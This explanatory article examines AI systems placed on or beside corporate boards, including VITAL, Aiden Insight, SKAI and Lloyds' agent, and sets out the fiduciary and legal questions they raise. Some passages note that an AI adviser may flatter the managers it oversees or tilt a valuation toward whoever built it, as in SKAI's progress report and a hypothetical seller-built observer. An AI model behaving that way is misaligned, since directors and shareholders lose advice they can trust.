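# AI systems in corporate governance roles and the fiduciary questions they raise

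## Boards, directors' duties and the AI systems given seats so far

A board of directors holds legal authority over a company's affairs and appoints and supervises its managers. Since 2014, a few companies and state funds have given artificial intelligence (AI) systems a place on or beside their boards. Most of these systems supply analysis to the directors or attend meetings without a vote. In one well-documented case, the Kazakh sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna also gave its system, SKAI, a vote.

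Company law assumes that directors are people, or at least entities run by people. Shareholders can sue directors, vote them out and demand explanations. An AI system has no money to pay damages, and somebody else chose its instructions and data. A company that offers an AI system a seat therefore has to decide whose interests it will serve, and the human directors have to decide how far they may rely on it. Lawyers discuss both questions in terms of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to use power held on another's behalf loyally and carefully.

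### What a board does and what it cannot see

Shareholders normally elect the board. The board hires the chief executive, approves the strategy and the largest transactions, and replaces managers who fail. Some directors are executives of the company. The others, called outside or non-executive directors, have no management job there, and this separation from the managers makes them useful as supervisors.

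That distance also leaves outside directors short of information. They typically meet only a few times a year, and many sit on several boards at once, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, which draws on conversations with more than 50 board chairs, vice-chairs and committee heads in 2024. Before each meeting they work through a dense pack of papers written largely by managers. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, treat this as an instance of the agency problem, the risk that people who run a business for its owners will run it for themselves. The board relies almost entirely on executives for the figures it uses to judge their performance.

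Much of the case for AI in the boardroom is that directors with a capable system can read public filings, market data and years of old board papers without asking a manager to summarise them. But one chair whom the INSEAD researchers interviewed asked how AI could make a board more independent of management if it had learned only from management's data. The researchers also describe a board that relied on surveys of the company's own employees when it approved a health and safety plan. Contractors had not taken part, so an AI system reading the same surveys would have missed them too. Accidents fell among employees but rose at the contractors' sites.

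### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable diligence. A director who approves a merger without reading the papers risks breaching this duty, even if the merger turns out well. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own or a third party's. Directors usually breach it by standing on both sides of a deal, for example by selling land to the company at a price they helped set.

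Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a board decision, even one that lost money, if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. A shareholder who sues over a bad acquisition must therefore challenge how the board decided, or the directors' interests, before a judge will consider whether the price was foolish. The reasoning is that judges know an outcome the directors could not have known, and that directors who feared a lawsuit over every loss would avoid taking risks. Countries differ in how firmly their courts apply the rule.

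AI advice can strengthen or weaken directors' protection under the business judgment rule. Good analysis leaves a board better informed, as the duty of care requires, but a board that simply adopts the analysis has arguably made no judgment for the rule to protect. Davison (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reports a warning from a legal consultancy in South Africa that directors who take an AI model's output as their own decision risk losing the rule's protection. Bana and Julka take a similar position on company law generally, holding that directors cannot delegate their fiduciary duties to a system, however much it shapes their discussion. The duty of loyalty raises a different problem, because although software has no financial or family interests of its own, the people who built it may have an interest in what the board decides.

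Companies have long had people in the boardroom who are not ordinary directors, and three such arrangements are relevant to the AI cases. A board observer attends meetings and receives board papers but cannot vote. A nominee director is put on the board by a particular shareholder, creditor or group, called the appointor. Codetermination is employees' legal right to take part in governing their company, including by electing board members.

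### VITAL: a vote, a veto or a press release

The first AI appointment came on 13 May 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund that invested in treatments for age-related disease, announced that a program called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) had joined its board. VITAL searched data on life science companies, including their financing, clinical trials and intellectual property, and predicted which investments would succeed. Its maker, Aging Analytics UK (2014), said the first version used "basic algorithms". Charles Groome of the fund conceded in Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* that VITAL did not yet amount to AI.

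Writers still disagree about whether VITAL voted. In Deep Knowledge Ventures' *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), the partners said they were giving the software an equal vote on investment decisions as a sign of their long-term aim of having software allocate a portfolio by itself. Business Insider reported the vote as fact and counted VITAL as the board's sixth member. INSEAD Knowledge also credits the program with full voting power, and Bana and Julka write that it earned actual voting rights, citing a 2017 interview in the Japanese business paper Nikkei. Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023) is more cautious, saying that VITAL "purportedly" received the right to vote.

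That interview suggests instead that VITAL had no vote. As reproduced in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, the fund's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, says: "We treat it as a member of our board with observer status." The partners had agreed to make no investment that VITAL did not corroborate. Two years later Kaminskiy told Kahn (2019), in *Learning to love the bot*, that the fund had used the program mostly as a veto and did not invest if it found red flags. Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, also classes VITAL as non-voting and adds that Hong Kong company law did not permit anything more.

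The account of VITAL as an observer is better supported than the claim that it had a vote. It comes from the man who headed the board, is less flattering to the fund, and fits the law. The claim of a vote comes from publicity for the appointment, and Aging Analytics launched VITAL as a product the same day, hoping to license it to other funds. Kaminskiy's description that week, in Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014), also makes VITAL sound more like a research tool than a board member. He said the board consisted of five anonymous partners and that VITAL supplied its analysis before they decided anything.

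Whatever it was called, VITAL had a good deal of influence because the partners had agreed to make no investment without its approval. That approval was required even when all five partners supported an investment, whereas they could have outvoted an ordinary sixth member. The partners remained free to drop the requirement.

Kaminskiy had ties to both the fund and the software. The Center for Biogerontology and Regenerative Medicine in Moscow had helped to develop VITAL, and the Biogerontology Research Foundation noted when it made Kaminskiy a trustee that he had co-founded and helped to finance the centre. He was therefore an interested party when he later credited VITAL with the fund's survival, on the grounds that it had kept the partners away from "overhyped projects". Kahn reported that by 2019 the fund had shifted its focus and no longer used the program.

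### Aiden Insight at International Holding Company

Ten years passed before a large listed company did something similar. In February 2024 International Holding Company (IHC) of Abu Dhabi, then worth about $238 billion and the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, created a post of AI observer for a system named Aiden Insight. IHC gave it a non-voting place at board meetings and tasks including risk assessment, support for strategic planning, and monitoring of ethics and compliance (IHC, 2024). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, built the system with Microsoft. Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards* reported that the underlying product, BoardNavigator, runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The system attended its first board meeting on 6 May 2024 (IHC, 2024), and INSEAD Knowledge reports that the minutes formally record its contributions.

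In February 2025 IHC (2025) named a different maker, the Abu Dhabi company Aleria, and described Aiden Insight as developed entirely in the Emirates. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* treats the G42 version as an early pilot. A second version followed in May 2025 and ran on IHC's own premises so that board data did not have to pass through an outside cloud service. By then the system was also generating reports, managing workflows and carrying out tasks for IHC's senior executives, duties that a human board observer would not normally have. The executives had adopted some of its recommendations. It was therefore working for the managers while advising the board that supervises them.

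IHC (2025) published examples of the system's advice from the board meeting on first-quarter results, which showed revenue up 41.1% on the year before, to 27.2 billion dirhams. The recommendations were to arrange the group for tax efficiency, keep capital allocation disciplined, watch exposure to technology and energy markets, and strengthen the focus on information technology and AI. A competent finance director could have written most of these. IHC also listed a recommendation to integrate the system's insights across the company's governance processes through Aleria's "collaborative ecosystem". A board would expect a human observer who urged wider use of an employer's products to declare the connection. The announcement does not make clear whether the model or someone in the press office produced this advice.

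The original arrangement involved an even closer tie, because G42 and IHC both belonged to a business empire controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, as Elbahrawy (2024) pointed out in *UAE's biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft*. Sheikh Tahnoon also chaired IHC's board, so the chairman controlled the system's supplier. This does not prove that the advice was slanted, but in its 2025 announcements IHC praised the system warmly and mentioned no error by it and no occasion on which the directors rejected its view. Other Abu Dhabi investors have adopted similar systems. Middle East AI News mentions an AI adviser to the board of the state fund ADQ, and Mubadala, another state investor, has a system called Maia.

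### Alice Ing, Lloyds and some doubtful cases

Much less is on record about Alice Ing, which the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, an Australian industry body, appointed in 2024. Bana and Julka call it a virtual adviser to the board, valued for its knowledge of property data. They don't name its maker or mention it having a vote. By that description, Alice Ing is an AI adviser, a system that provides analysis to the board as a whole, and its human name does not imply a larger role.

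Lloyds Banking Group, the most prominent company on the list, made the most cautious move. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board's work. Citing *The Times*, Birchall (2026) writes in *Bots in the boardroom* that executives and directors use the agent to plan agendas, prepare analysis before high-level meetings and help counter human bias. Bana and Julka describe it as a pilot. Neither Birchall nor Bana and Julka report that the agent has a vote or observer status.

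Some lists of AI directors include entries that the facts don't support. Bana and Julka record that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, disclosed in 2018 that an AI system called Einstein regularly attended the software company's executive meetings. Those are meetings of managers, and a seat there carries none of a director's authority. Duke University nevertheless counts Salesforce among firms that in effect appointed an AI system to the board.

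### How common each use is

Directors use AI far more often than boards give it a seat. The highest figures come from OnBoard (2026), which sells software for running board meetings and surveyed 531 governance professionals. Of the directors who replied, 92% used AI for board work, up from 69% in the company's 2025 survey. People who answer a software vendor's survey probably like software more than directors in general do, so the rise is more believable than the 92% figure itself. In the same survey, 63% of boards had no policy on the use of AI, and only 6% had one that they enforced with signatures and reviews. In 2024 interviews by INSEAD, which sells a course called "AI for Boards", very few of the chairs and committee heads had made AI part of their boardroom work, though some had tried it for personal tasks.

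Most of this use is clerical or preparatory. Deloitte, which sells audit and consulting services, found that boards use AI mainly to review reports, summarise materials and prepare questions. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which services investment funds and handles about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy minutes. A few boards go further. One Austrian chair in the INSEAD interviews had a language model simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, and the board concluded that the deal carried more risk than it was willing to take. McEnteggart has heard of boards that used AI to break a deadlock, which is usually the chair's job.

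Birchall reports that 49% of directors say their board is actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans as AI improves. The figure comes from Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, and the sample of more than 400 included chief executives and finance chiefs as well as directors. In June 2026, Board Intelligence (2026) published a higher figure, 84%, for boards "debating" which decisions should remain human-led. The gap probably reflects the wording, since debating a question takes less work than actively reviewing it. Both figures describe discussions, which a board can have even if it has no AI system to restrict.

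Two other surveys are easy to misread as measures of adoption. The consultancy Protiviti, with the board-recruitment platform BoardProspects, surveyed 772 board members for its *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026). The 26% figure covers any discussion of AI, which might concern the company's products or staffing rather than the board's own use of AI. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, 99% of executives thought that the board should be using AI for oversight. PwC sells audit and advice, and the executives were giving their opinion of what the boards that oversee them should do, not reporting what those boards already did.

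The only evidence on AI systems with actual board seats is individual cases and practitioners' impressions. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but called the practice "very uncommon".

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a company has nine directors. A shareholder with 40% of the shares has built an AI observer and placed it on the board, where it attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. The board must decide whether to buy a business from the same shareholder for $200 million.

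The shareholder's stake does not align its interests with the company's. If the business is worth only $150 million, the company would overpay by $50 million. The shareholder would gain that $50 million as the seller and bear 40% of the loss, or $20 million, as a part-owner of the buyer. It would gain $30 million overall, and the other shareholders would lose $30 million.

Even if all nine directors are honest and have no personal stake in the sale, they still have to judge the price, and one of the analyses they have comes from a system the seller built. That system could favour the purchase without anyone having instructed it to. If its valuation starts from the seller's own sales forecasts, and those are optimistic, $200 million may look like a bargain.

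## Choosing the role: tool, adviser, observer or voting member

In the hypothetical $200 million purchase, the seller's AI system attended the meeting as an observer. It could have misled the directors just as badly if they had consulted it through an app at home or read its valuation in the board papers. Besides choosing a title for an AI system's role, a board therefore has to decide what the system can read, when its advice arrives, who receives it and what the system can block.

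### Four roles in order of power

The least powerful role is a tool that each director uses alone. Diligent, which sells software for running board meetings, offers one called AI Board Member, though it is not a member of the board. It draws on board packs, committee minutes, policies, past decisions, public filings and news, and shows each director only what they already have permission to see. A director can have it play an activist investor or a cyber expert. It responds only to questions, shows the answer only to the person who asked, and cannot block anything.

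An AI adviser gives every director the same analysis, normally in writing before the meeting. It may work from the same papers as an AI tool does. It cannot react to the discussion because it does not attend. It has no formal power to block a decision, though directors can agree among themselves to give it that power, as the partners at Deep Knowledge Ventures did with VITAL.

An AI observer follows the meeting as well as the papers. Axios reported that G42 promised Aiden Insight would supply "real-time insights to inform discussions and guide decisions" at IHC by combining the company's own data with market trends. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD, whom Stern (2026) interviewed for *Aye, robot*, describes one version of an observer as a coach that comments when invited, for example to point out that a director has not had a chance to speak. In a more ambitious version, the system has a human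 voice and can ask to intervene at any time, though neither version can block a decision.

An AI director has everything an observer has, plus a vote. On paper, it can therefore help defeat a motion, but most countries require directors to be human, so the vote may have no legal effect.

### The case for a vote

In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li proposes changing the law so that AI systems can serve as independent directors with their own duties of care and loyalty. She argues that term limits, outside audits and fuller disclosure have failed to produce directors who are truly independent of management, and that AI could succeed. She borrows a point from Eugene Volokh's work on AI judges, that society needs compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges. On that view, software should be judged by whether it fulfills the legal purpose of the position, not by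 whether it has the inner qualities of a trustworthy person.

Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, explains that the artificial directors in Li's proposal would be a minority on the board, alongside a required number of human ones. They would have votes and fixed terms, and shareholders could sue them. Li writes that "AI should function in a capacity between a human fiduciary and a tool." She concedes that such a system would lack social connections and struggle with hard ethical dilemmas, and might become a "super director" that dominates the discussion.

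Resnick (2026), in *The Independence Illusion*, defends Li by criticizing human outside directors, who rarely reach a board without management's approval and often move in the same circles as the people they supervise. Courts examine money and family ties closely but treat friendship less consistently. Resnick's main example is the payments company Block, whose board paid $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music service owned by a friend of Jack Dorsey, Block's head. A Delaware court dismissed the shareholders' suit while calling the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision". Delaware judges do sometimes act on friendship. In another case Resnick cites, they inferred from the shared ownership of a private plane that two directors were too close to an interested party. Resnick objects that nobody can predict where judges will draw the line, and argues that an AI director would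 have no friends to protect.

None of this explains why the system needs a vote, since a blunt enough report could have shown Block's directors that Tidal was a bad buy. In *Why Not Appoint an Algorithm to Your Corporate Board?*, Pugh (2019) argues that other directors would find a vote harder to disregard than a report and would need compelling reasons to oppose it. An AI director could also break ties.

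A single AI vote changes a board's decision only when the human directors are evenly or almost evenly split. Suppose that everyone attends, that a motion needs more votes for than against, and that the chair has no casting vote. With nine human directors and one AI director, the AI vote changes the result only if the people split five to four in favour and the AI votes against, creating a tie that defeats the motion. With eight human directors, it matters only if they split four to four and the AI breaks the tie by voting in favour. The same pattern holds for other odd and even numbers of human directors. In all other cases, the human directors can outvote the AI without giving a reason.

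In 2014, Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, similarly called VITAL's supposed vote a gimmick, no different from "the algorithm making a suggestion and the board voting on it" (quoted in Kamalnath, 2020, *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence*). His remark doesn't hold for close votes, but a board that usually agrees before it votes may never have one.

### Advice without a vote

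Kamalnath agrees with Li about the problem but would start with a weaker remedy. She blames many board failures on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement over a realistic assessment of the alternatives. Directors who have served together for years hesitate to challenge people they regard as friends. An AI system, she writes, "will not be afraid to upset its friends". It could also help directors handle large volumes of information. In the Australian case ASIC v Healey, directors complained that crucial information had been lost in a very large board pack.

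Her most useful suggestion is that a director who has doubts but keeps quiet could use the system's recommendation as a basis for speaking up. This works better with an adviser than with a private tool, because colleagues can more easily dismiss an answer one director got from a chatbot than a recommendation in a report everyone has read.

Kamalnath proposes that the system give reasons so that directors can judge its advice. She compares it with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which listed the studies behind each cancer treatment it recommended. Some of its recommendations were "unsafe and incorrect", according to IBM's internal documents, which is a good reason to keep doctors in charge. She also warns that a system trained on past board decisions may absorb their biases, and that a technology officer close to top management may leave those biases in place.

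A proposal from Nottingham Law School would require directors to consult AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions*, Zhao starts from the existing rule that directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they decide. Zhao argues that if AI makes more information reasonably available, a director who ignores it is no longer properly informed. The duty to be informed would therefore create a "derivative duty" to consult AI, and the board would have to disclose how it responded to the AI's suggestions. Lawmakers could limit the duty to listed companies or to certain kinds of decision. Zhao accepts that collecting the data could be expensive and that directors might lose skills by relying on the system.

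The disclosure half of this proposal is stronger than the consultation half. A board can satisfy a duty to consult by running the software and ignoring the output, but a duty to explain its response forces it to read the advice. Under Zhao's suggested procedure, the AI system would first discard unsuitable options, and the directors would choose among the rest. The board would never see the discarded options, so a mere adviser would have more power over them than a voting director would. The board could reduce this risk by asking for a list of the discarded options and the reasons for rejecting them.

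Others expect the standard of care to rise even without a new statute. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, suggests that as AI lets boards analyse more, stakeholders may expect more diligence from them. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which would gain from such expectations. *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, questions whether the law should still excuse directors from liability unless they were grossly negligent, given what advanced analytics can now predict. Neither argument is a reason to give the system a board seat, because directors can consult an adviser that never attends a meeting.

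Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, told Birchall that AI could eventually sit in on meetings and interrupt to say, "Hang on, I think you're falling into this trap." But she said giving it a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Her opposition carries some weight because a software supplier might be expected to favour as large a role as possible, though a supplier might also want to avoid the liability that could come with a vote. Bana and Julka draw the same line between supporting a decision and having the authority to make it.

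### Who chooses the system

Luca Enriques of Oxford and Dirk Zetzsche of Luxembourg doubt that any of these roles would make a board independent. Their paper *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* criticises the habit of comparing flawed people with imaginary, flawless machines. They ask of any system, "is the human being that selects or controls the firm's tech conflicted?" If so, the conflict passes into the technology.

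An AI system could end up serving managers without anyone rigging the software. The head of information technology usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief, so managers have a large say in which systems the company buys. Suppliers know this and design products that suit managers. Managers also control much of the company data that the system needs. A company might hope that an algorithm would design a fairer executive pay package than consultants do, but the algorithm would learn from existing pay practices and from forecasts that the executives supplied, so the package would serve whoever controlled the process.

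Directors might also become less vigilant. Good boards have learned to question a chief executive's choice of figures, but Enriques and Zetzsche fear that they will do so less when the figures seem to come from an objective machine.

The customer for an AI director can be the chief executive, whom the directors are supposed to supervise. In an anecdote in Birchall, the head of Diligent told a chief executive about Diligent's board bot. The chief executive offered to replace a couple of directors with it and asked whether it could cost half as much as they did. "I want to make them nervous," the chief executive said, partly joking.

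Resnick replies that human directors are biased too, in ways that they cannot explain and that no disclosure rule can cure, whereas engineers can audit and correct software. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection from AI, and Enriques and Zetzsche themselves accept human performance as the benchmark. But it does not settle who controls the corrections. If the engineers answer to the chief executive, the ease of changing the system is a danger, because they can also change it in the chief executive's favour. Shareholders can at least vote out a director who is too friendly with management.

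The objection is therefore strongest when managers buy and run the system. It is much weaker if independent directors choose the supplier, approve the instructions and obtain some data that managers did not prepare. Enriques and Zetzsche want a board committee to oversee such technology and companies to disclose their arrangements for it, but they don't call for a ban.

Some of their other doubts look weaker now. In 2020 they thought software would be unable to handle matters of discretion, but AI systems have since outscored human boards in at least one experiment. The argument about conflicts does not depend on weak software, because a more capable system would serve a conflicted controller better. In *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), their shorter version, the two professors accept that machines might solve the problem once people give up control of companies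 altogether, though they expect people to have more pressing concerns than corporate governance by then.

"A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law", Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall, adding that nobody can vouch for its fitness to be a director. This is a strong objection to giving AI a vote but hardly one to using it as a tool, since directors who use a tool remain responsible for their decisions. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers raises a concern that applies to every role: "How can you test what an algorithm tells you is right?" He thinks AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on something that few of them understand, whereas Kamalnath hopes it will reduce groupthink.

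Heminway, a law professor and board member, says Li's article did not persuade her even to raise the idea of artificial directors with her boards. But she also asks how different they are from the public AI tools directors already rely on, which were never customised for board work. These tools are worse in one respect, because colleagues may not know that a director is using one.

### What a seat adds

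Two practical arguments for giving an AI system a seat hold even if the system is not neutral. Everyone in the room hears the same advice, and no one has to ask for it.

Private tools do badly on the first count. In the $200 million purchase, one director might ask a tool for the main risks, another might ask for help with a speech in favour, and the other seven might ask nothing. They would come to the meeting with different figures and might struggle to tell whether they disagreed about the business or had just worded their questions differently. A written report to the whole board would fix this, and the system could provide it without having a seat. But if the report relies on the seller's optimistic forecasts, all nine directors start from the same mistake, whereas separate enquiries might have led at least one of them to test the forecasts.

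Advice is more valuable when directors don't have to ask for it, because they often don't know what they have missed. Nobody on the board that relied on an employee safety survey thought to ask about the contractors. But a board can get much of this benefit by giving an adviser standing instructions. It could require the adviser to report to every director before the meeting on each purchase above a set value and each deal with a large shareholder.

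An adviser of this kind cannot respond to what happens in the meeting. The chief executive may produce a new figure on the day, or the directors may talk themselves into ignoring a risk described on page 80. Only a system that follows the discussion can respond to either in time. Bana and Julka describe a trial at the Austrian company Giesswein in which AI was most useful for interrupting settled patterns of thinking, though the participants were executives rather than outside directors. The system does not need formal standing to take part live. A chair can invite it for one agenda item, as they might an outside lawyer.

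If the system has a written right to attend board meetings, the directors have to remove it openly. Without that right, a chief executive who dislikes its questions could quietly ask the chair not to invite it again. The right offers limited protection, because a board that granted it by resolution can normally withdraw it the same way.

Live participation also has risks that written advice avoids. Megan Pantelides of Board Intelligence warned Stern that if AI records every remark in the boardroom, investors who sue the directors may be able to obtain the record. Stern adds that directors who are listening to a computer's voice are not listening to each other. Private Company Director's *AI* suggests that a seemingly "infallible" voice could intimidate directors into rubber-stamping decisions, whereas a written report sent three days before the meeting gives them time to check the advice.

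Pugh hopes that directors would find an AI vote hard to disregard. Requiring the board to record in its minutes why it rejected an AI adviser's view would do more to achieve this, because every director would have to consider the argument, including those in a comfortable majority.

The table lists common purposes with the least powerful role that serves each of them. None of them calls for an AI vote.

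| Purpose | Least powerful role | What the board should add |
|---|---|---|
| Digest a long board pack or prepare questions | Tool | Directors still read the key papers |
| Rehearse the case against a deal | Tool | The director tells colleagues where the argument came from |
| Give all directors the same second opinion | Adviser | Independent directors choose the supplier and some of the data |
| Raise risks that nobody asked about | Adviser | Standing instructions on which decisions need a report |
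| Help a hesitant director to dissent | Adviser | The report reaches everyone before the meeting |
| Make the board answer the advice | Adviser | Minutes give the reasons for rejecting it |
| Stop a doubtful deal from slipping through | Adviser | A negative report triggers an outside valuation, and the directors then decide |
| Point out that one person is dominating the discussion | Observer, by invitation | Access to the discussion but not to the papers |
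| Challenge a new figure during the meeting | Observer, by invitation | Access to the papers for that item |
| Keep the system in the room when the chair objects | Observer with a written right to attend | A rule that only the full board can remove it |
| Break a tie | None | A casting vote for the human chair |
| Take responsibility for a decision | None | Human directors |

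## Checking whether the law permits the role

A board can get AI advice without giving the system a vote, but some owners will want it to vote anyway, and the Kazakh government has already tried this with SKAI. A company considering any of the four roles should first find out whether the law that governs it requires directors to be human, how far the board may delegate its decisions, and who besides the directors may attend or advise. Delaware, the United Kingdom and Germany all rule out an AI vote, but they differ on the other two points.

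### Must a director be a human being?

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies. Under section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law, a board consists of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A natural person is a human being, so neither an AI system nor a company can be a director, even though the law treats companies as persons for purposes such as owning property and being sued. Other parts of section 141 let a company's founding documents change the default rule, but this requirement has no such exception. Many other states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that also requires directors to be individuals.

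The British rule is looser. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have "at least one director who is a natural person." An AI system still cannot be one of the other directors, because the Act describes a director as a "person" throughout. In English law that word covers companies and other bodies as well as human beings, but not software, which cannot own anything, owe a duty or be a defendant.

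A British company can, however, have another company as a director, provided that at least one of its directors is human. Parliament voted to end this in 2015, mainly because corporate directors made it hard to see who controlled a business. The ban, in section 156A, allows for exceptions, and ministers had still not brought it into force ten years later. Anyone planning to use a corporate director should check that this is still the case.

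German public companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board. Sections 76 and 100 of the Stock Corporation Act require every member of either board to be a natural person with full legal capacity, which excludes children, companies and software. If shareholders elected an AI system to the supervisory board, section 250 would make the election void from the start, without anyone having to ask a court to cancel it.

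### May the board hand over its decisions?

A company could try to avoid these rules by keeping a fully human board that promises to do whatever the AI system recommends. The rules on delegation limit this, though they allow a good deal of automation below board level.

Section 141(a) of the Delaware statute requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" let a board delegate daily management, as the boards of all large companies do. In Grimes v. Donald (1996), a shareholder complained that a board had given up its authority by promising its chief executive a large payment if the directors interfered unreasonably with his work. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected the claim and treated an informed decision to delegate a task as an ordinary business judgment. A board can therefore let software set prices or approve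 small loans within limits the board has chosen and can change, but letting software decide whether to sell the company would be much harder to defend.

British companies usually set their delegation rules in their articles of association, the company's internal constitution. The government's standard articles allow directors to delegate powers to any "person or committee" they think fit. Software is neither, but the directors can still authorise an employee to use it. Section 173 of the Companies Act also requires each director to "exercise independent judgment", so a director who had agreed always to vote with the system would be in breach even if its advice was excellent. German law, as written, is stricter. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility, and section 111 bars supervisory board members from having others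 perform their tasks.

A veto such as VITAL's falls between advice and delegation. Directors keep the decision if they adopt a policy of rejecting any investment the system advises against and can drop that policy at any meeting, but they arguably give the decision away if they sign a binding contract to follow the system. Delaware loosened its law in 2024 by letting a company promise a shareholder that it will obtain the consent of specified "persons or bodies" before taking certain actions. An AI system is neither a person nor a body, but the shareholder who runs it could hold the right of consent and follow its output each time. The system's output would then determine in practice whether the company could take those actions, although the veto would legally belong to the shareholder.

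### Who may attend or advise?

Neither the Delaware statute nor the Companies Act forbids a board from consulting software or letting it follow a meeting. Both largely let the company decide whether non-directors may attend. Directors may generally rely on advice if they do so reasonably. The main danger of a very influential adviser is that a court might treat the person or company behind it as a shadow director.

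Under section 109 of the German Stock Corporation Act, people who sit on neither the supervisory board nor the management board should not take part in supervisory board meetings, although the board may call in experts and informants to discuss individual items. A human observer with a permanent seat would therefore be a problem. Because the section refers to persons, a company could argue that an AI observer is equipment and falls outside the rule. That argument is weaker when an outside supplier can see what the system records. It is safer to bring the system in for a specific item, as the board would an expert.

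A German board should also check the European Union's AI Act if it wants the system to assess staff. The Act lists systems that inform decisions on promotion and dismissal as high-risk, but it does not list general advice to boards.

### SKAI: one vote in seven

Samruk-Kazyna manages the Kazakh state's holdings in industries such as oil, mining, energy and railways. The government is its only shareholder and appoints and removes its directors, according to *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft document for a Hong Kong share listing by KTZ, the fund's railway company. SKAI became a member of the board on 26 September 2025, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 annual report. Kanat Sharlapayev, an economic aide to the president, had left the day before.

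Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced the appointment a week later, after the fund had presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum. SKAI is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and draws on regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs in a closed network on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, so the information stays in the country. Kazakhtelecom is one of the fund's portfolio companies, so the board takes advice from a system hosted by a business it oversees.

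The fund called SKAI an "independent" member, but the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that SKAI had only one of seven votes and that people would write its prompts, which the public would never see. Technology specialists the outlet consulted called the appointment a publicity stunt, though one thought a well-chosen dataset could make the system useful.

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) gives a fuller account. Bektenov, the prime minister and chair of the board, stressed that the fund should support domestic producers. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from them had risen 75% over nine months, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge,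 and forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its plan for the year.

The percentage is right, but another comparison in the same account looks wrong. It gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers in 2024. There cannot have been fewer contracts than producers in 2024 unless many producers shared contracts. The mistake could be SKAI's or a press officer's. Either way, SKAI reportedly gave the kind of progress update that a procurement manager would normally give, and it flattered the managers the board is supposed to supervise.

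Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items" at this first meeting. None of these accounts records how SKAI voted or mentions a disagreement with the human members. By the end of 2025, SKAI had taken part in six of the seven meetings held since its election. Samruk-Kazyna attributes members' absences only to "objective reasons". A meeting held between SKAI's election in September and its debut in October would explain the one it missed.

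*Summary of the Constitution of the Company*, an appendix on KTZ's charter and Kazakh company law in the same Hong Kong document that describes SKAI's seat, presents the legal difficulty. It states, "Only individuals may serve as members of the Board of Directors," and adds that members may not delegate their duties to others. The appendix is about the railway company, but the rule comes from the national law on joint stock companies, which also governs Samruk-Kazyna. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers SKAI's appointment a breach of national law. He mentions no penalty or court case and does not give the regulator's reasoning, but the rule on individuals is the obvious ground.

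The fund now describes SKAI more modestly. At the launch, it was a digital member with voting rights. In the KTZ document, from mid-2026, it is "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and decision-making. Calling the appointment a pilot does not obviously make it lawful, since a rule that only individuals may serve applies to short appointments too. The word "additional" could help the legal case more if it means that the legal board consists of the humans alone and SKAI works alongside it.

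The public record does not support that reading very well. In April 2026, after a human member left, the Kazakh stock exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) said the board now had "seven people". Six human members remained, so the seventh was apparently SKAI. That summer, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page gave SKAI the same title as the ordinary human members, who by then numbered seven.

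SKAI has kept its seat partly because Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government that made the appointment. A challenge would have to come from a regulator within the same state or from an outsider, such as a lender, with a reason to dispute a particular decision. A private company with several shareholders could not count on avoiding a challenge, because a shareholder who lost the vote could bring one.

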